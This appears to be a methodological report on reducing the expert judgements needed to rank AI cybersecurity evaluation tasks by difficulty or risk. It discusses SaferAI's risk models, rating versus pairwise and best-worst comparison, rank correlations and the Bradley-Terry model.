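# Reducing the number of expert judgements needed to rank AI evaluation tasks

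## Why evaluation tasks are ranked and what the judgements cost

AI developers, government institutes and independent researchers measure what AI systems can do by setting them tasks, such as finding the flaw in a program or repairing a piece of code. A fixed collection of tasks is called a task battery. Most batteries yield a single score, the share of tasks a system solves, which doesn't show which tasks it solved. A system that solves the ten easiest of 40 tasks gets the same score, 25%, as one that solves ten of the hardest. Judging what a score means for safety therefore requires knowing how the tasks compare in difficulty, or in the harm that becomes more likely once an AI can do them.

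A few sets of evaluation tasks come with a usable measure of difficulty. The rest need human judgement, and the people who can tell whether one software exploit is harder than another are few and busy. The number of possible comparisons also grows much faster than the number of tasks. Researchers in educational measurement and psychometrics (the statistics of mental testing) have long worked on getting a reliable ranking from a small number of judgements, and most of the known methods come from those fields.

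### A ranked list in use

SaferAI, an organisation that works on AI risk management, has produced risk estimates that rely on ranked tasks. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) models the risk from nine kinds of cyberattack. In one, a criminal group of about ten people breaks into a small or medium-sized company through a public web application and holds its data to ransom. Each model splits the risk into factors: how many groups attempt the attack, how often, how likely they are to succeed at each step, and how much damage a successful attack does. SaferAI asked experts how these factors change as AI systems improve, because hardly any data exist on that.

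The experts need a description of the AI system they are to imagine, and a benchmark task provides one. In the companion paper, *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025) ask the expert to suppose that a given task is the hardest one an AI can solve, and then to give the value of the risk factor. "Hardest" means that the AI solves this task more than nine times out of ten, solves the easier ones too, and mostly fails on anything harder, so the question only makes sense if the tasks are ranked by difficulty.

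SaferAI took its tasks from two batteries. *Cybench* (Zhang, Perry and colleagues, 2024) contains 40 capture-the-flag tasks, competition exercises in which a team proves that it has broken into a system by retrieving a hidden piece of text. Each task has a first solve time, the time that the fastest human team took, which ranges from a few minutes to more than 24 hours. *BountyBench* (Zhang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) contains 40 real vulnerabilities from 25 open-source projects. For each one, a bug bounty programme had paid the person who reported it. An AI can attempt each vulnerability in three modes: Detect (find a flaw without being told what it is), Exploit (attack a flaw from its description) and Patch (repair it). SaferAI used Detect, the hardest mode. The payments range from $10 to $30,485, but SaferAI found that they did not match difficulty well, so it made its own ranking with the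 help of language models.

SaferAI also uses the order to turn a test result into a risk estimate. The best BountyBench result that Murray and colleagues had in 2025 came from Codex CLI, OpenAI's coding agent, running the o3 model. The agent solved five Detect tasks, ranked 3, 5, 29, 35 and 41 by SaferAI, and those ranks add up to 113. A hypothetical system that solved every task in order from the easiest would reach a total of 105 at the fourteenth task (1 + 2 + … + 14) and exceed 113 at the fifteenth. SaferAI therefore treats task 14 as the hardest that the agent can do.

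That sum depends on the position of every task in the list. Suppose the task at 41 belonged at 31, which would push the task at 35 to 36. The sum would drop to 104 and the count would stop at 13. SaferAI has no estimates for tasks 4 to 13, so misplacing one task by ten positions would move the agent from task 14 to task 3.

### Difficulty for people, difficulty for AI, and risk

"Harder" can mean harder for people, which first solve time is meant to measure, or harder for AI systems. Risk is distinct from both, and means how much more likely some harm becomes if an AI can do the task. The SaferAI methodology defines difficulty by the success rate of a representative sample of AI models, but orders Cybench tasks by first solve time, a human measure. This substitution is partly justified because AI systems have rarely solved a Cybench task with a long first solve time while failing the shorter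 ones, though how well first solve time measures difficulty at all is open to dispute.

In BountyBench the orders come apart. SaferAI's ranking is a rough stand-in for human difficulty, since one of its four ingredients is an estimate of how long a person would need. It has these four tasks among its 47 entries:

- at 4, an open redirect in Gradio, a library for building web interfaces (a link on a trusted site that sends visitors wherever an attacker likes);
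- at 41, a flaw in the Python packaging tool setuptools that lets an attacker run code;
- at 42, a flaw in the web server Gunicorn that lets an attacker slip a concealed request past other checks;
- at 47, a flaw in the machine-learning library PyTorch Lightning that lets an attacker run code.

The Codex agent solved the setuptools task and failed the Gradio one, so the order of those two is reversed for that agent. Experts in SaferAI's ransomware study thought the Gunicorn task might add more risk than later tasks at the step where attackers first get into the victim's network, because it is closer to the web flaws that such attackers exploit. The only later task they had to consider was PyTorch Lightning. This evidence is thin, since it comes from one agent with three attempts per task and one remark in a workshop, but it is enough to show that a single list cannot serve for all three meanings.

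An earlier pilot gave similar results. In *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation*, Murray, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) gave experts five Cybench tasks and asked how likely a criminal group would be to create working malware if each task in turn were the hardest its AI could solve. The baseline probability, without AI, was 25%. Of the five experts with estimates for every task, two gave a lower probability for Unbreakable (first solve time 123 minutes) than for Network Tools (42 minutes), two gave a higher one, and one gave the same figure for both. One of the two who gave a lower probability wrote that the longer task was more tedious and required less creativity.

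An expert asked only "which is harder?" has to guess what the questioner means by "harder", and two experts who guess differently will seem to disagree about the tasks.

### What the judgements cost

For the ransomware model, Murray and colleagues counted ten risk factors and five tasks per benchmark, so each expert makes 50 estimates. Each estimate includes a best guess, a lowest and a highest plausible value, and a degree of confidence that the truth lies between those two values, along with written reasons. The procedure is a Delphi study, in which experts answer alone, discuss one another's answers and then answer again. Two rounds therefore require 100 estimates, or 400 figures, from each expert. SaferAI describes the process as weeks or months of work at the experts' own pace, and its methodology paper gives a figure of up to a month of part-time work for one risk model.

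Few experts agree to take part. SaferAI approached 43 cybersecurity experts and nine accepted, and those nine covered only one of the nine attack models. The pilot had asked for much less, a single two-hour online workshop with $200 for those who could take payment. Of the 20 experts invited, 11 accepted, but two of them could not attend and two more left after the first hour. Seven remained, and answers from two of them were discarded because they had misunderstood the question.

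SaferAI reduced the number of estimates in two ways. It skipped any factor whose probability of success was already 85% or more without AI, since AI could add little. It also asked about only a few tasks, which reduced the number more. Ten factors across all 40 tasks of a benchmark would require 400 estimates per expert per round, and using five tasks reduces that to 50.

To choose the tasks, Murray and colleagues start at one end of the ranked list and pick tasks at fixed intervals, so that the sample runs from easy to hard. They then replace a pick with one of its immediate neighbours if the neighbour adds a skill or type of attack that the rest of the sample lacks. They repeat this with a wider neighbourhood until the sample is varied enough. Since neighbours have nearly the same difficulty, a swap adds variety and barely changes the spacing. The five tasks given to the human experts were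 at places 3, 16, 31, 42 and 47 in the BountyBench ranking.

Sampling makes the scale coarser. SaferAI rounds down to the nearest sampled task, so an AI whose hardest solved task is number 30 counts as having reached only number 16. Sampling also doesn't reduce the work of ranking, because all the tasks must be ranked before five can be picked at intervals for the experts. SaferAI used language models to rank the tasks and had one expert rank a subset as a check.

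### Forty tasks and 780 pairs

If experts ranked the tasks instead, using pairwise comparison, they would decide in each judgement which of two tasks is harder or riskier. In a battery of n tasks, each task can be compared with n − 1 others. Multiplying n by n − 1 counts every pair twice, so there are n(n − 1)/2 pairs.

| Tasks | Pairs |
| --- | --- |
| 5 | 10 |
| 10 | 45 |
| 20 | 190 |
| 40 | 780 |
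| 80 | 3,160 |

Doubling the number of tasks roughly quadruples the work of comparing every pair. This report uses 40 tasks as its example, the published size of both Cybench and BountyBench. A full set of comparisons has 780 pairs, and every task appears in 39 of them. If a comparison takes two minutes (an assumption, for scale only), one expert needs 26 hours to judge each pair once, and nine experts who all judge every pair need 234 hours in total. Reading the tasks takes much less time. The pilot allowed seven and a half minutes to read a task and make a first estimate, and at that rate 40 tasks take five hours.

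Many of the 780 comparisons are redundant. An expert who finds A harder than B and B harder than C will almost certainly find A harder than C. But human judgements are not perfectly consistent, so working out how many pairs one can safely leave out takes statistics as well as logic.

SaferAI's rankings have more than 40 entries, with 42 for Cybench and 47 for BountyBench. The Cybench paper lists 40 tasks, and the code repository holds the other two. For BountyBench, Zhang and colleagues list 40 bounties, as does the BountyBench website. Murray and colleagues write 40 where they introduce the benchmark and 47 where they rank it. An entry-by-entry comparison finds all 40 published bounties in the ranking, plus seven other entries. Five of these concern software that does not appear in the published benchmark (imaginAIry, Open WebUI, PaddlePaddle, Intel's Neural Compressor and LlamaIndex). Another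 is a flaw involving "Buffer internals". The last, at place 32, reads only "CVE-2024-41", which is how the identifier of the Django flaw at place 33 begins, so it is probably a fragment and not a task. It is unclear where the other six came from, but the BountyBench repository may have held more tasks than the paper, as with Cybench.

The seven extra entries affect the result slightly. SaferAI took task 14, the PaddlePaddle flaw, as the limit of AI ability on BountyBench in 2025, but that flaw is not among the 40 on which Zhang and colleagues tested the Codex agent. Without the seven extra entries, the agent's five solved tasks are at positions 2, 4, 25, 30 and 36. These positions add up to 97, and the count stops at 13, a file-deletion flaw in the chat application LibreChat. That flaw is at 16 in the longer list, so the error here is about two places.

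### How far two orders agree

A method that uses fewer than 780 comparisons may rank the tasks somewhat differently from the full set, and experts disagree with each other in any case. Rank correlations measure how closely two rankings agree. The pilot's five tasks are enough to show how they work. The table shows four experts' final estimates, each with its rank from least to most risky. It omits the expert who gave two tasks the same estimate, because ties complicate the formulas.

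| Task | First solve time | Expert 1 | Expert 3 | Expert 5 | Expert 7 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| It Has Begun | 7 min | 28% (1) | 28% (1) | 25.5% (1) | 25.5% (1) |
| Network Tools | 42 min | 45% (3) | 35% (3) | 27% (2) | 28% (2) |
| Unbreakable | 123 min | 40% (2) | 32% (2) | 30% (3) | 30% (3) |
| Just Another Pickle Jail | 244 min | 60% (4) | 55% (4) | 33% (4) | 33% (4) |
| Frog WAF | 330 min | 70% (5) | 70% (5) | 38% (5) | 38% (5) |

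Spearman's rank correlation is 1 − 6Σd²/(n(n² − 1)), where d is the difference between a task's two ranks and n is the number of tasks. It is 1 for identical orders, −1 for opposite orders and about 0 for unrelated ones. Expert 1's order matches the order of first solve times except that the two middle tasks are swapped. The ranks of those two tasks each differ by 1 and the rest don't differ, so Σd² is 2 and the correlation is 1 − 12/120 = 0.9.

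Kendall's rank correlation, usually written τ (tau), is the number of pairs of tasks that the two lists put in the same order, minus the number that they put in opposite orders, divided by the total number of pairs. Here nine of the ten pairs agree and one does not, so τ is (9 − 1)/10 = 0.8. For 40 tasks, a τ of 0.8 means that the two lists disagree on 78 of the 780 pairs. Spearman's measure squares the differences in rank, so it gives more weight to one task that is far out of place than to several that are slightly out.

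Kendall's W extends the idea to any number of raters. It uses the sum of the ranks that each task received. The more the raters agree, the further these sums lie from their average. W is the sum of the squared deviations from that average, divided by its largest possible value, which is m²(n³ − n)/12 for m raters and n tasks. For the four experts, the rank sums are 4, 10, 10, 16 and 20, with an average of 12. The squared deviations add up to 152 out of a possible 160, so W is 0.95.

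W runs from 0 to 1, but the lower end of the scale is misleading when there are few raters. For two rankings, W equals (1 + Spearman's correlation)/2, so two unrelated rankings score about 0.5. This affects how to interpret claims that one expert's ranking agrees with one automatic ranking, a comparison for which Murray and colleagues name W as a suitable measure.

The W of 0.95 overstates the experts' agreement. The five tasks have first solve times from seven minutes to five and a half hours, which makes them far easier to tell apart than adjacent tasks in a list of 40. The experts also worked through them in order of first solve time, and some told Murray and colleagues that they felt drawn to raise the probability with each new task. W depends only on ranks, so it doesn't reflect differences in the probabilities the experts gave. All four ranked Frog WAF as the riskiest task, but two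 gave the criminals a 70% chance of success and the other two gave them 38%.

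## What to ask the expert: ratings, pairs, short rankings or best and worst

Experts can agree on an order and still differ widely on the numbers, as SaferAI's experts did over Frog WAF. To rank tasks, an evaluator can ask experts to give each task a number, or to compare tasks and say which is harder. Researchers have tested both approaches on essays, legal documents, exam papers and single words, but hardly at all on AI evaluation tasks.

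### Five forms of question

In a rating, the expert reads one task and gives it a score, say from 1 (trivial) to 9 (beyond almost every professional). Rating 40 tasks takes 40 answers, and sorting the scores puts most of the 780 pairs in order. But with only nine possible scores, at least 70 pairs will be tied, even if the expert spreads the tasks as evenly as possible.

An expert can instead estimate how long a competent person would need for the task. Minutes and hours mean the same to everyone, ties are rarer, and an evaluator can check an estimate by timing someone doing the task. But the estimate only measures difficulty for people, and a task can take a long time as much because it is tedious as because it requires skill, as one expert found with Unbreakable.

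A pairwise comparison gives the order of one pair of tasks. If the expert ranks a small set instead, the number of ordered pairs rises quickly, because a ranking of k tasks contains k(k − 1)/2 of them. *From PAC to Instance-Optimal Sample Complexity in the Plackett-Luce Model* (2019) gives the example of a ranking of four items, which contains six pairs.

In best-worst scaling, which the marketing researcher Jordan Louviere developed in 1991, the expert picks only the two extremes of a set, here the hardest and easiest tasks. In a set of k tasks, each extreme forms a pair with each of the k − 1 others, and the two extremes share one pair, so the answer settles the order of 2k − 3 pairs. For four tasks, that is five of the six pairs. If A is the hardest and D the easiest, as in the example in *WASSA-2017 Shared Task on Emotion Intensity* (2017), only the order of B and C remains unknown. The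 share falls in larger sets, to 13 of 28 pairs for a set of eight.

The table shows what one expert would have to do to cover the 40-task battery once. It relies on an arrangement of 130 sets of four tasks in which every pair appears together exactly once. Each time the expert is shown a task counts as one "reading".

| Form of question | Answers | Readings | Relations |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
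| Score from 1 to 9 | 40 | 40 | up to 710 |
| Time estimate | 40 | 40 | up to 780 |
| Pairwise comparison | 780 | 1,560 | 780 |
| Ranking of four | 130 | 520 | 780 |
| Hardest and easiest of four | 130 | 520 | 650 |

### Why six relations are not six pieces of evidence

The last column overstates the information from every format except the pairwise comparison. Six separate comparisons among four tasks have 64 possible outcomes (2⁶), but a ranking of the four has only 24 because it rules out loops in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. A comparison therefore carries at most one bit, and a ranking of four carries at most 4.6 (the base-2 logarithm of 24). Picking the hardest and the easiest of four gives five relations, but it has only 12 possible outcomes and so carries at most 3.6 bits.

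A single oversight can also cause several errors in a ranking. If an expert misses a shortcut in task A and ranks A first of four tasks when it belongs last, all three comparisons between A and the other tasks are wrong. If three experts had each compared A with a different one of those tasks, each would have had a chance to notice the shortcut.

An analyst who breaks rankings into pairs and treats the pairs as independent judgements will therefore usually overstate the precision of the result. One remedy is to discard most of the pairs. *Two-Sample Testing on Ranked Preference Data and the Role of Modeling Assumptions* (2020) splits each ranking so that no item is in more than one pair. This makes the pairs independent under the Plackett-Luce model, a standard model of rankings, but leaves only two pairs from a ranking of four. Fitting the Plackett-Luce model to whole rankings avoids discarding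 pairs. The model treats a ranking of four tasks as a series of choices: the hardest of the four, then the hardest of the remaining three, then the harder of the last two. At each step, the probability of choosing a task is e raised to its scale value, divided by the sum of the same quantity over all the tasks still available. With two tasks, this is the Bradley-Terry model. *Modelling rankings in R* (Turner, van Etten and colleagues, 2018) describes free software that fits the Plackett-Luce model to rankings of subsets.

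Scores are the extreme case, because an expert's 40 ratings imply hundreds of pairwise comparisons but are still only 40 judgements. Benton and Gallacher (2018), in *Is comparative judgement just a quick form of multiple marking?*, note that converting one marker's marks into pairs would be pointless, since the pairs would only reproduce that marker's order.

### The case for comparing

Experts use rating scales differently. In a simple model, an expert's score for a task is the sum of the task's difficulty, the expert's severity and random error. If two experts each score a different seven of 40 tasks, a gap between one expert's score and the other's may come from the tasks or from the experts. When one expert compares two tasks, the same severity applies to both and cancels out. It cancels only if it is the same for every task. An expert who has never worked on cryptography may overrate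 the difficulty of every cryptography task, and this will affect comparisons as well as scores.

People are also inconsistent with themselves. Kiritchenko and Mohammad (2017), in *Best-Worst Scaling More Reliable than Rating Scales*, had crowd workers score English words and phrases from −4 (extremely negative) to 4 (extremely positive). When the same worker saw the same term again, a few minutes to a few days later, the score changed in 37% of cases, by 1.27 points on average.

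That study mainly aimed to compare ratings with best-worst scaling. Workers gave 20 ratings to each of 3,207 terms, and others picked the most positive and the most negative term from sets of four until the total number of answers was the same. Kiritchenko and Mohammad then split each method's answers randomly into halves and correlated the rankings from the two halves. This split-half reliability was 0.98 for best-worst scaling and 0.95 for ratings. Best-worst scaling reached 0.95 with three answers per term in each half, while ratings needed ten. The gap was far larger for 83 positive phrases containing a negation, such as "nothing wrong", where reliability was 0.79 for best-worst scaling and 0.17 for ratings.

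However, each best-worst answer requires reading four terms, while a rating requires reading only one. With three best-worst answers per term, experts read 12 terms for every term in the list, compared with ten for the ratings, so the 70% saving in answers comes with slightly more reading. This hardly matters for single words, but it could cancel the saving for evaluation tasks that take minutes to read. Kiritchenko and Mohammad did not measure the time or mental effort either method required.

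*Estimation from Pairwise Comparisons* (2015) reports seven experiments that recorded time. In each, 100 crowd workers either gave numbers or made comparisons, judging things like the area of circles, the distance between cities and the relevance of search results. In six of the seven experiments, comparisons inferred from the numbers had more errors than direct comparisons. The error rate for circles was 17% when inferred and 6% when direct, and for piano notes it was 29% and 20%. The exception was advertising taglines, where inferred comparisons had an error rate two percentage points lower. Taglines have no correct order, so "error" there meant disagreement between workers. Comparing was faster in all seven experiments. The median time to complete a set of questions was 31 seconds for comparing ages and 70 seconds for estimating them, and 251 seconds for comparing taglines and 342 seconds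 for rating them.

Converting numbers into comparisons discards the size of the differences, so the same paper also estimated the underlying values in three of the experiments without converting the numbers, using the answers of five workers at a time. For distances between cities, the task most similar to estimating completion time, the average squared error was 0.168 from comparisons and 0.330 from numbers. For counting spelling mistakes, the errors were nearly equal, at 0.358 from comparisons and 0.350 from numbers.

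### JudgmentBench

The best evidence from highly trained experts comes from law. In *JudgmentBench*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) had Claude Opus 4.6 complete each of 30 legal tasks at three levels of quality, instructing it to be excellent, good or intermediate in qualities such as depth and precision. Fifty-one practising lawyers, with a median of ten years' experience, then judged the results. On half of their tasks they scored each piece of work against a rubric, a list of criteria with points attached, and on the other half they compared the pieces in pairs. This gave 1,539 rubric scores and 1,530 preferences.

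Comparisons recovered the intended order far better than rubric scores did, with a mean rank correlation of 0.908 against 0.150. The gap was smaller for single judgements. Comparisons favoured the better work 66.9% of the time and rubric scores 54.2%, where guessing would give 50%. The correlations differ more because each order pooled about 50 judgements and each task had only three levels to rank, so swapping two neighbours lowers the correlation from 1 to 0.5.

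Length may explain much of the advantage. The better piece was longer in 99.3% of pairs. Yang and colleagues had the weaker pieces rewritten to be longer and showed 300 of the new pairs to lawyers who had judged the originals. The share preferring the excellent work fell from 70.3% to 43.7%, so a majority chose the longer, supposedly weaker piece. They estimate that about 66% of the original advantage over guessing was associated with length. These results don't cleanly measure bias towards length, because rewriting may have improved the weaker pieces in other ways, and a longer legal answer is often more thorough.

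The lawyers ranked pieces of work whose quality the researchers had set in advance, whereas nobody has set the difficulty of the tasks in an evaluation battery. The rubrics were also much more detailed than a score from 1 to 9, and a different rubric might have worked better. The study supports using comparisons to get a ranking from busy professionals, but it can't show how much they would help with a list of exploits.

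### The case against

English exam boards have tried comparisons on a large scale, with less favourable results. Gill (2022), in *The concurrent validity of Comparative Judgement outcomes compared with marks*, re-analysed 20 data sets in which examiners had compared exam scripts with the marks removed. For each pair, Gill checked whether the examiner's choice or the original marks agreed better with the two candidates' results on their other papers in the same subject, a measure called concurrent validity. The marks did better in 16 of the 20 data sets. In one English Language exercise, the correlation with results on the other papers was 0.66 for decisions implied by marks and 0.57 for direct comparisons. In one Geography exercise, direct comparisons did better, with a correlation of 0.34 against 0.27 for marks.

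The 20 data sets come from ten exercises, several of which Gill split by exam session. Marks did better than comparisons in eight of the ten exercises. Both methods were tested against marks on other papers, which may favour marking. If judges making comparisons reward qualities that mark schemes leave out, their results will agree less with those marks without being worse. Gill mentions this possibility and a simpler one, that a quick overall comparison is a poorer judgement than a careful mark.

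Benton and Gallacher had reached a similar conclusion using 150 school essays that one group of examiners had compared in pairs and 17 others had each marked. They replaced every real comparison with an artificial one, won by whichever essay a given marker had scored higher. The artificial comparisons predicted the pupils' other English results about as well as the real comparisons did. Marks were also easy to adjust for severity, by subtracting each marker's average and dividing by the spread of that marker's scores. This adjustment removed almost half of the advantage that randomly paired comparisons had over a single mark. This evidence suggests that comparisons work because they collect many quick judgements from many people and combine them in a statistical model, and an evaluator could do the same with scores.

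*Critiquing the rationales for using comparative judgement* (Kelly, Richardson and Isaacs, 2022) questions the theory behind the method. It traces the claim that people compare better than they score to two psychologists, Louis Thurstone and Donald Laming. Thurstone worked with things people can take in almost at once, such as handwriting samples, and doubted that his method suited very mixed material. Laming argued that all judgements are comparisons, but added that they are "little better than ordinal" and that people without an objective basis for a judgement are easily swayed. A judge comparing long documents may forget the first by the end of the second and fall back on a private standard. The paper also rejects the idea that a comparison is valid simply because experts made it.

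One study of judges gives some support to the worry about private standards. Leech and Chambers (*Research Matters 33*, Cambridge University Press & Assessment, 2022) had judges think aloud and found that some compared scripts directly, while others marked each script again or went through it question by question.

Most of the evidence against comparisons depends on a good mark scheme. An earlier study by Gill and Bramley found that examiners were better at relative judgements than at absolute judgements made without a mark scheme. An expert asked to rate a software exploit from 1 to 9 has no mark scheme either. Comparisons are therefore the safer default for difficulty and risk, unless the evaluator can write down what each score means and give all experts some tasks in common, to correct for how harshly each expert scores.

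At least one study has tested comparisons against correct answers. Marcoci, Webb and colleagues (2023), in *Validating a forced-choice method for eliciting quality-of-reasoning judgments*, showed people two written arguments about the same problem and asked which team had justified its answer better. People with experience in judging reasoning chose the argument for the more accurate answer 74.4% of the time, and novices did so 62.2% of the time, which suggests that a single comparison by an expert is informative but often wrong.

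### Minutes per answer

Measured times vary with the material, but a comparison usually takes less time than a careful score.

| Material | One comparison | One score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Legal work (Yang and colleagues) | 1.9 min | 4.7 min |
| Essays of about 500 words (Benton and Gallacher) | 3.5 min | about 7 min |
| Primary-school writing, faster half of judges (cited by Kelly and colleagues) | 3.3 min | 15–20 min |
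| Reports of experiments (cited by Kelly and colleagues) | 33 s | 51 s |

A battery needs more comparisons than scores, though. Each comparison involves two tasks, so scoring every task once takes as long as five comparisons per task at the lawyers' speeds, or four at the essay markers' speeds. The essay study used 13.4 comparisons per essay, which took about as long as marking every essay three times but predicted other results only as well as marking them twice.

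Short rankings make better use of experts' time than pairs. Benton, Gill and colleagues (2022), in *A summary of OCR's pilots of the use of Comparative Judgement*, timed examiners in 20 exercises run by OCR, an English exam board. Across exercises, examiners averaged 2.8 to 8.8 minutes to judge a pair of scripts and 8.4 to 16.9 minutes to rank a set of four. Total time rose roughly in line with the number of decisions, at five to six minutes each, counting k − 1 decisions for a set of k scripts. A set of four therefore takes about as long as three pairs but yields six pairwise relations instead of three. For one English Language paper, a study with 169 sets of four (1,014 relations) took 46.5 hours. Another study of the same paper used 999 separate pairs, and the three studies of that kind took between 71.6 and 139 hours. The two English studies led to grade boundaries within two marks of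 each other.

At that pace, covering the 40-task battery once would take one expert about 71 hours in pairs and 35 hours in sets of four. The relations from one ranking overlap, so the real saving is less than half. Larger sets give more relations per decision but are harder to keep in mind. Jones and Davies (2023), in *Comparative judgement in education research*, suggest ranking for five items or fewer. Sets of four are a reasonable compromise, and an expert who cannot easily tell the middle two apart can give just the hardest and the easiest.

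### Wording, ties and how much to read

Comparison studies usually use one short question. Jones and Davies give examples such as "The better writing?" and "Which item best elicits mathematical problem-solving?" The second is about the test items themselves, as a question about an evaluation battery would be. Exam boards have also long asked senior examiners to compare the difficulty of papers. A short question lets experts use their own knowledge, but it also makes them weigh many things at once. Marcoci and colleagues cite a study that found 15 dimensions on which people judge an argument.

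For AI tasks the wording has to name the kind of difficulty, or the harm. An evaluator might ask one of these:

- Which task would take a competent security professional longer?
- Which task would fewer current AI agents complete?
- If an AI could reliably do one of these tasks, which would do more to help a criminal group break into a small company?

Each question needs its own scale. Asking an expert two questions about the same pair adds little reading, so it takes much less work than running two separate exercises. Jones and Davies recommend that researchers first do some of the judging themselves to see how it feels and how long it takes.

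Experts will sometimes want to answer that two tasks are equal. The basic Bradley-Terry model does not allow ties, and Yang and colleagues did not offer them in comparisons. Forcing a choice does little harm when several experts see the same pair, because a split vote will show that the tasks are close. When only one expert sees a pair, a forced guess looks like a confident answer. The model that Turner and colleagues implement accepts ties, so an evaluator can offer them without discarding data. "I cannot tell" needs a separate button, because a tie is evidence that the tasks are close, while an expert who doesn't know the technology has given no evidence about them. The lawyers in JudgmentBench could skip tasks outside their field.

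For agentic tasks, in which an AI works through many steps with software tools, reading probably takes the largest share of experts' time. The judges in the essay study took 3.5 minutes over about 1,000 words, which is close to ordinary reading speed, so deciding added almost no time. At that speed, reading two tasks with 3,000 words of instructions, code and solution notes each would take about 20 minutes. If experts read every task afresh at the pace of SaferAI's pilot, seven and a half minutes each, comparing all pairs would take 195 hours (1,560 readings) and comparing sets of four would take 65 hours (520 readings). People remember what they have read, though, and Benton and Gallacher suggest that this may be how judges in another exercise averaged 23 seconds per pair of essays.

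An expert can't read everything in a long task, but the instructions alone may not show what makes it hard. In a hacking task, for example, the difficulty often lies in a flaw that the instructions don't mention. It is more practical to give experts a brief of about a page, with the goal, the starting materials and the main steps of a known solution. Nobody appears to have tested how much such a brief changes experts' rankings, and seeing the solution could make a task look easier than it is. All the experts should get the same brief for each task, or differences in what they read will look like differences of opinion. JudgmentBench also gives a reason to keep the briefs for different tasks equal in length. If lawyers favour the longer document, security experts may assume that the task with the longer brief is harder.

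## Turning incomplete comparisons into one scale

A task "wins" a comparison when the expert judges it harder, or riskier if that was the question. When experts have judged only some of the 780 pairs, counting wins is an unfair way to rank the tasks, because they have been compared with different opponents. A middling task compared only with easy ones can win more often than a hard task compared only with the hardest. *Efficient Bayesian Inference from Noisy Pairwise Comparisons* (Aczel, Theis and Wattenhofer, 2026) gives this as the reason win rates are not enough to rank AI systems from a limited set of comparisons.

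Suppose experts have given 24 answers about four tasks, and nobody has compared B with C.

| Pair | Answers | First task harder | Second task harder |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A and B | 8 | 5 | 3 |
| A and C | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| A and D | 4 | 3 | 1 |
| B and D | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| C and D | 8 | 5 | 3 |

A won 10 of its 14 comparisons and D won 4 of 14. B and C each won 5 of 10, so counting wins ranks them equally. But eight of B's ten comparisons were against A, the strongest task in the table, while eight of C's ten were against D, the weakest.

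### The Bradley-Terry model

The Bradley-Terry model corrects for this by giving every task a scale value, measured in logits, and assuming that the log odds of task A beating task B equal A's value minus B's. Two tasks with the same value each win half the time against each other. A task wins 73% of the time against one that is 1 logit lower, 88% at 2 logits and 95% at 3. Newman (2022), in *Efficient computation of rankings from pairwise comparisons*, traces the model to Ernst Zermelo, who published it in 1929. Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry rediscovered it in 1952.

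Because values can be added and subtracted, the model can place two tasks relative to each other even if nobody has compared them. If A is 1.5 logits above C and B is 0.5 logits above C, then A is 1 logit above B. In *Paired comparison methods*, a chapter on comparing exam standards, Bramley (2007) gives this as the reason the method works when some pairs are missing.

A task's strength is e raised to its scale value, which makes the formulas simpler. If A and B have strengths a and b, A wins with probability a/(a + b). The likelihood of a set of answers is the product of the probabilities of the individual answers, and the fitted values maximize this product. At the maximum, each task's expected number of wins equals its actual number. Only differences between scale values affect the probabilities, so the analyst also has to fix the origin, usually by making the values average zero.

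No formula gives the best values directly, but a computer can find them by repeated updates. In Newman's version, a task's new strength is one sum divided by another:

- for each win, add the opponent's strength divided by the two strengths together;
- for each loss, add 1 divided by the two strengths together;
- divide the first total by the second.

A win over a strong opponent therefore adds more to the top of the fraction, and a loss to a strong opponent adds less to the bottom. In the example, all four tasks start with strength 1. Each of A's ten wins adds 1/2 to the top and each of its four losses adds 1/2 to the bottom, so A's new strength is 5/2 = 2.5. B's update uses this new value for A. Its three wins over A add 3 × 2.5/3.5 = 2.14 to the top, its two wins over D add 1, and its five losses to A add 5/3.5 = 1.43 to the bottom. B's new strength is 3.14/1.43 = 2.2. The same calculation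 gives C a strength of 1.21, so B is ahead of C after one pass. The table shows the scale values (the logarithms of the strengths, shifted to average zero).

| | A | B | C | D |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Start | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| After one pass | 0.56 | 0.43 | −0.17 | −0.82 |
| After two passes | 0.93 | 0.63 | −0.57 | −0.99 |
| Final | 1.07 | 0.71 | −0.71 | −1.07 |

The final values make the 24 answers about 16 times as probable as they would be if all four tasks were equally hard. B and C have the same record, but B ends up 1.42 logits higher, so the model predicts that experts would judge B harder than C about four times in five.

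Newman's update needed about 12 passes on simulated data with 1,000 players, compared with about 1,270 for Zermelo's original update. Either update takes only a moment for 40 tasks.

Researchers routinely fit the model with most pairs missing. *Measuring Scalar Constructs in Social Science with LLMs* (Licht, Sarkar and colleagues, 2025) used three collections of political texts in which people had compared between 1% and 11% of the possible pairs. Those percentages are low mainly because the collections are large, with 334 to 3,499 texts. Each text was still compared with 20 to 38 others on average. In a battery of 40 tasks, comparing each task with 20 others would require about half of all possible pairs.

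### How much one comparison tells

Some comparisons give much more information about the scale values than others. Suppose the model gives task A a probability p of beating task B, and the answer is scored as 1 if A wins and 0 if it loses. The surprise, defined as the answer minus p, is the slope of the log-likelihood with respect to the difference between the two tasks' values, so it determines how far the answer moves those values apart or together. The variance of the surprise is p(1 − p), which is the information that one comparison provides about that difference.

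| Difference in logits | Stronger task wins | Information | Comparisons needed to match one between equals |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 50% | 0.250 | 1 |
| 1 | 73% | 0.197 | 1.3 |
| 2 | 88% | 0.105 | 2.4 |
| 3 | 95% | 0.045 | 5.5 |
| 4 | 98% | 0.018 | 14 |

If an expert confirms that a task requiring a new exploit is harder than one requiring a password guess, the estimated difficulty values hardly change, because that answer was expected. The opposite answer would change them a lot, but it is rare. Methods that use earlier answers to choose each pair rely on the fact that some comparisons provide more information than others.

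The information about a task is the sum of p(1 − p) over all the comparisons in which it appears, and the standard error of its scale value is roughly 1 divided by the square root of that sum. Gao, Shen and Zhang (2021), in *Uncertainty quantification in the Bradley-Terry-Luce model*, prove the result behind this rule for large sets of randomly chosen pairs, even when most pairs are missing. The error in an item's value is approximately the sum of the differences between its actual and predicted outcomes, divided by its information. That sum has a variance equal to the information, so the error has a variance of about 1 divided by the information.

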